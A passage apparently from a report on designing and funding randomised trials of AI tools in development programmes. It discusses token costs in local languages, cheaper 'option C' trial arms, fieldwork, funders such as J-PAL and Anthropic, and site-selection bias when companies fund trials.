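The playbook also calls for cost data and for one fixed version of the tool, or a few versions. The Center for Global Development has proposed a public tracker in which researchers would enter the model, how much text it processed and what that cost in the local language. Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Languages rare in a model's training data tend to need more tokens for the same message, so an adviser that is cheap in English may be expensive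 in Kinyarwanda.

The Center for Global Development proposes a third trial group that receives a version a government could afford, which follows what the economist John List calls "option C". This group might use a cheaper model and get help from an ordinary official instead of a member of the research team. Suppose the best version raises a trader's monthly income by $10 and costs $8, while the affordable one raises it by $5 and costs $1. With $80,000 a month, a ministry could give the best version to 10,000 traders, who would gain $100,000 in total, or the affordable one to 80,000 traders, who would gain $400,000. A trial of the best version alone would not show that the affordable one is the better choice. However, dividing 900 people among three groups instead of two raises the standard error of each comparison by about 22%.

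### Fieldwork before and after a trial

Researchers can plan to test a moderator only if somebody has thought of it, and fieldwork is a good way to find one. If someone had done interviews in Kerala before 1996 like the ones Srinivasan and Burrell did later, Jensen could have recorded each boat's lenders in his weekly survey and tested whether they mattered.

Interviews can also help researchers avoid trials that are bound to fail. J-PAL's *AI for social good* describes an AI tool in India that detected tax fraud more accurately than existing methods. Tax collection did not improve, partly because the tax authority's procedures made it hard to act on the warnings. A few weeks in a tax office might have revealed this problem in advance.

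Fieldwork after a trial helps explain the result. The playbook recommends a process evaluation, which checks whether people used the tool as planned. In the Kenyan trial of AI advice, interviews at 20 shops that lost money and 20 that gained might have shown whether discounts came before or after the losses. They could not have proved what caused the losses, but they could have suggested a specific explanation to test in the next trial.

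Fieldwork costs much less than a trial, so researchers can do it in places where they can't afford a trial. In the invented country, the ministry could interview traders in Lakeside, on the Plains and in the Capital to find out whether they borrow, compete and take advice in the same ways as traders at the two trial sites. If traders in Lakeside sell only to their lenders, the ministry has reason to doubt that the result from the Hills applies to them, whatever their schooling.

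### Who will pay for the next trials

J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026) describes completed studies of AI in social programmes as "still scarce". J-PAL's programme, Project AI Evidence, pays for pilots and full trials. Lorvo (2026), in *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit*, reports that a dozen projects are under way and that a second call for proposals has closed. Philipp (2026), in *Project AI Evidence*, describes several. Researchers will study an AI teaching tool in Kenya from the company EIDU, which has agreements with 46 of the country's 47 counties, and another from Pratham, the Indian charity whose remedial teaching Gechter analysed. A third study, also in Kenya, tests Compass, a chatbot that helps young people describe skills they learned in informal work.

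Because EIDU has agreements with the counties, this trial could measure what a government would deliver. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation are also funding locally led studies of AI tools that help frontline health workers with diagnosis and referral, according to Global Health Hub Germany's *Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH)*. These studies should be more useful to the Rwandan official than another trial at a private chain like Penda.

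The largest sum comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) commits $200 million to outside research on preparing society for AI's economic effects. Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund could pay for roughly 7 to 40 projects. That is enough for coordinated trials in several countries. But the fund's priorities are mainly retraining, income support and ways for workers to share in AI's profits, and Anthropic describes its list as "somewhat US-centric", although it expects to fund work worldwide. The item closest to the needs of poor regions is a set of pilots that would give underserved people AI help with legal, medical and financial questions.

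Large grants suit coordinated trials but make it harder for small teams to take part. Anthropic will not directly fund anything below $1 million. J-PAL's *Project AI Evidence* (2025) invites proposals only from J-PAL's network of researchers, postdocs and PhD students. The Center for Global Development argues that local researchers are best placed to work with governments but find it hard to join such networks. A large fund could address this by requiring a local team to lead every site in a coordinated trial.

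Cheap AI tools may also make evaluation harder to pay for. Suppose a donor lets each project spend a tenth of its budget on evaluation. If AI cuts the cost of an advice service from $1 million to $200,000, the money for evaluation falls from $100,000 to $20,000, but surveying farmers costs as much as before. Donors could instead base evaluation budgets on how many people a government might eventually serve.

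Coordination takes time, a serious drawback when companies release new models every few months, but it need not take years. Researchers ran six trials of remote teaching for primary school pupils while schools were closed during the COVID-19 pandemic. Anthropic wants the teams it funds to publish what they learn at key milestones, and the Center for Global Development wants a registry where researchers post results before they write a paper. Early results may mislead because they come from people who have had the tool for only a few weeks. The playbook suggests combining several early measures into an index that predicts later outcomes. Researchers would have to check the index against actual incomes, since traders can use an adviser often, like it and still lose money.

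Without coordination, the current AI boom could produce many small trials whose results can't be combined. In 2012 Uganda's government stopped new pilots of mobile phone health services because there were already so many. Repeating a trial in a carefully chosen second region is less wasteful, but academic journals reward new ideas more than repeated tests. The Center for Global Development therefore asks funders to support trials of existing tools in new places. It also proposes prizes for researchers who report pilots that went no further, so that others don't repeat them.

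Moss, in *More evidence won't save development*, doubts that governments need more trials. He accepts that trials have helped with health programmes and aid to the poorest, but argues that the dominance of trials has weakened researchers' influence on the policies that make economies grow. Like Hanney's, his objection is strongest for questions about a whole economy and weakest for a ministry's decision to buy a particular tool.

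Many of the organisations paying for this evidence also sell AI. According to MIT News, Google's charitable arm and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, support Project AI Evidence alongside Canadian and British aid agencies and private philanthropists. This may affect which questions researchers ask, though it doesn't make the results wrong. A company gains from learning how to make its tool work better and has less reason to pay for a trial that compares the tool with a cheaper rival, an extra teacher or a cash payment. J-PAL's playbook recommends comparing AI with options that don't use it, and aid agencies and foundations could make this a condition of their funding.

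Funders can also influence results by choosing the sites. An AI company that picks the schools or markets for its own trial can cause the same site selection bias as in Opower's first ten trials, without anyone altering the data. The company could instead list every site where it would be willing to work, and independent researchers could choose among them by a published rule. Readers would then know which places the company left out.
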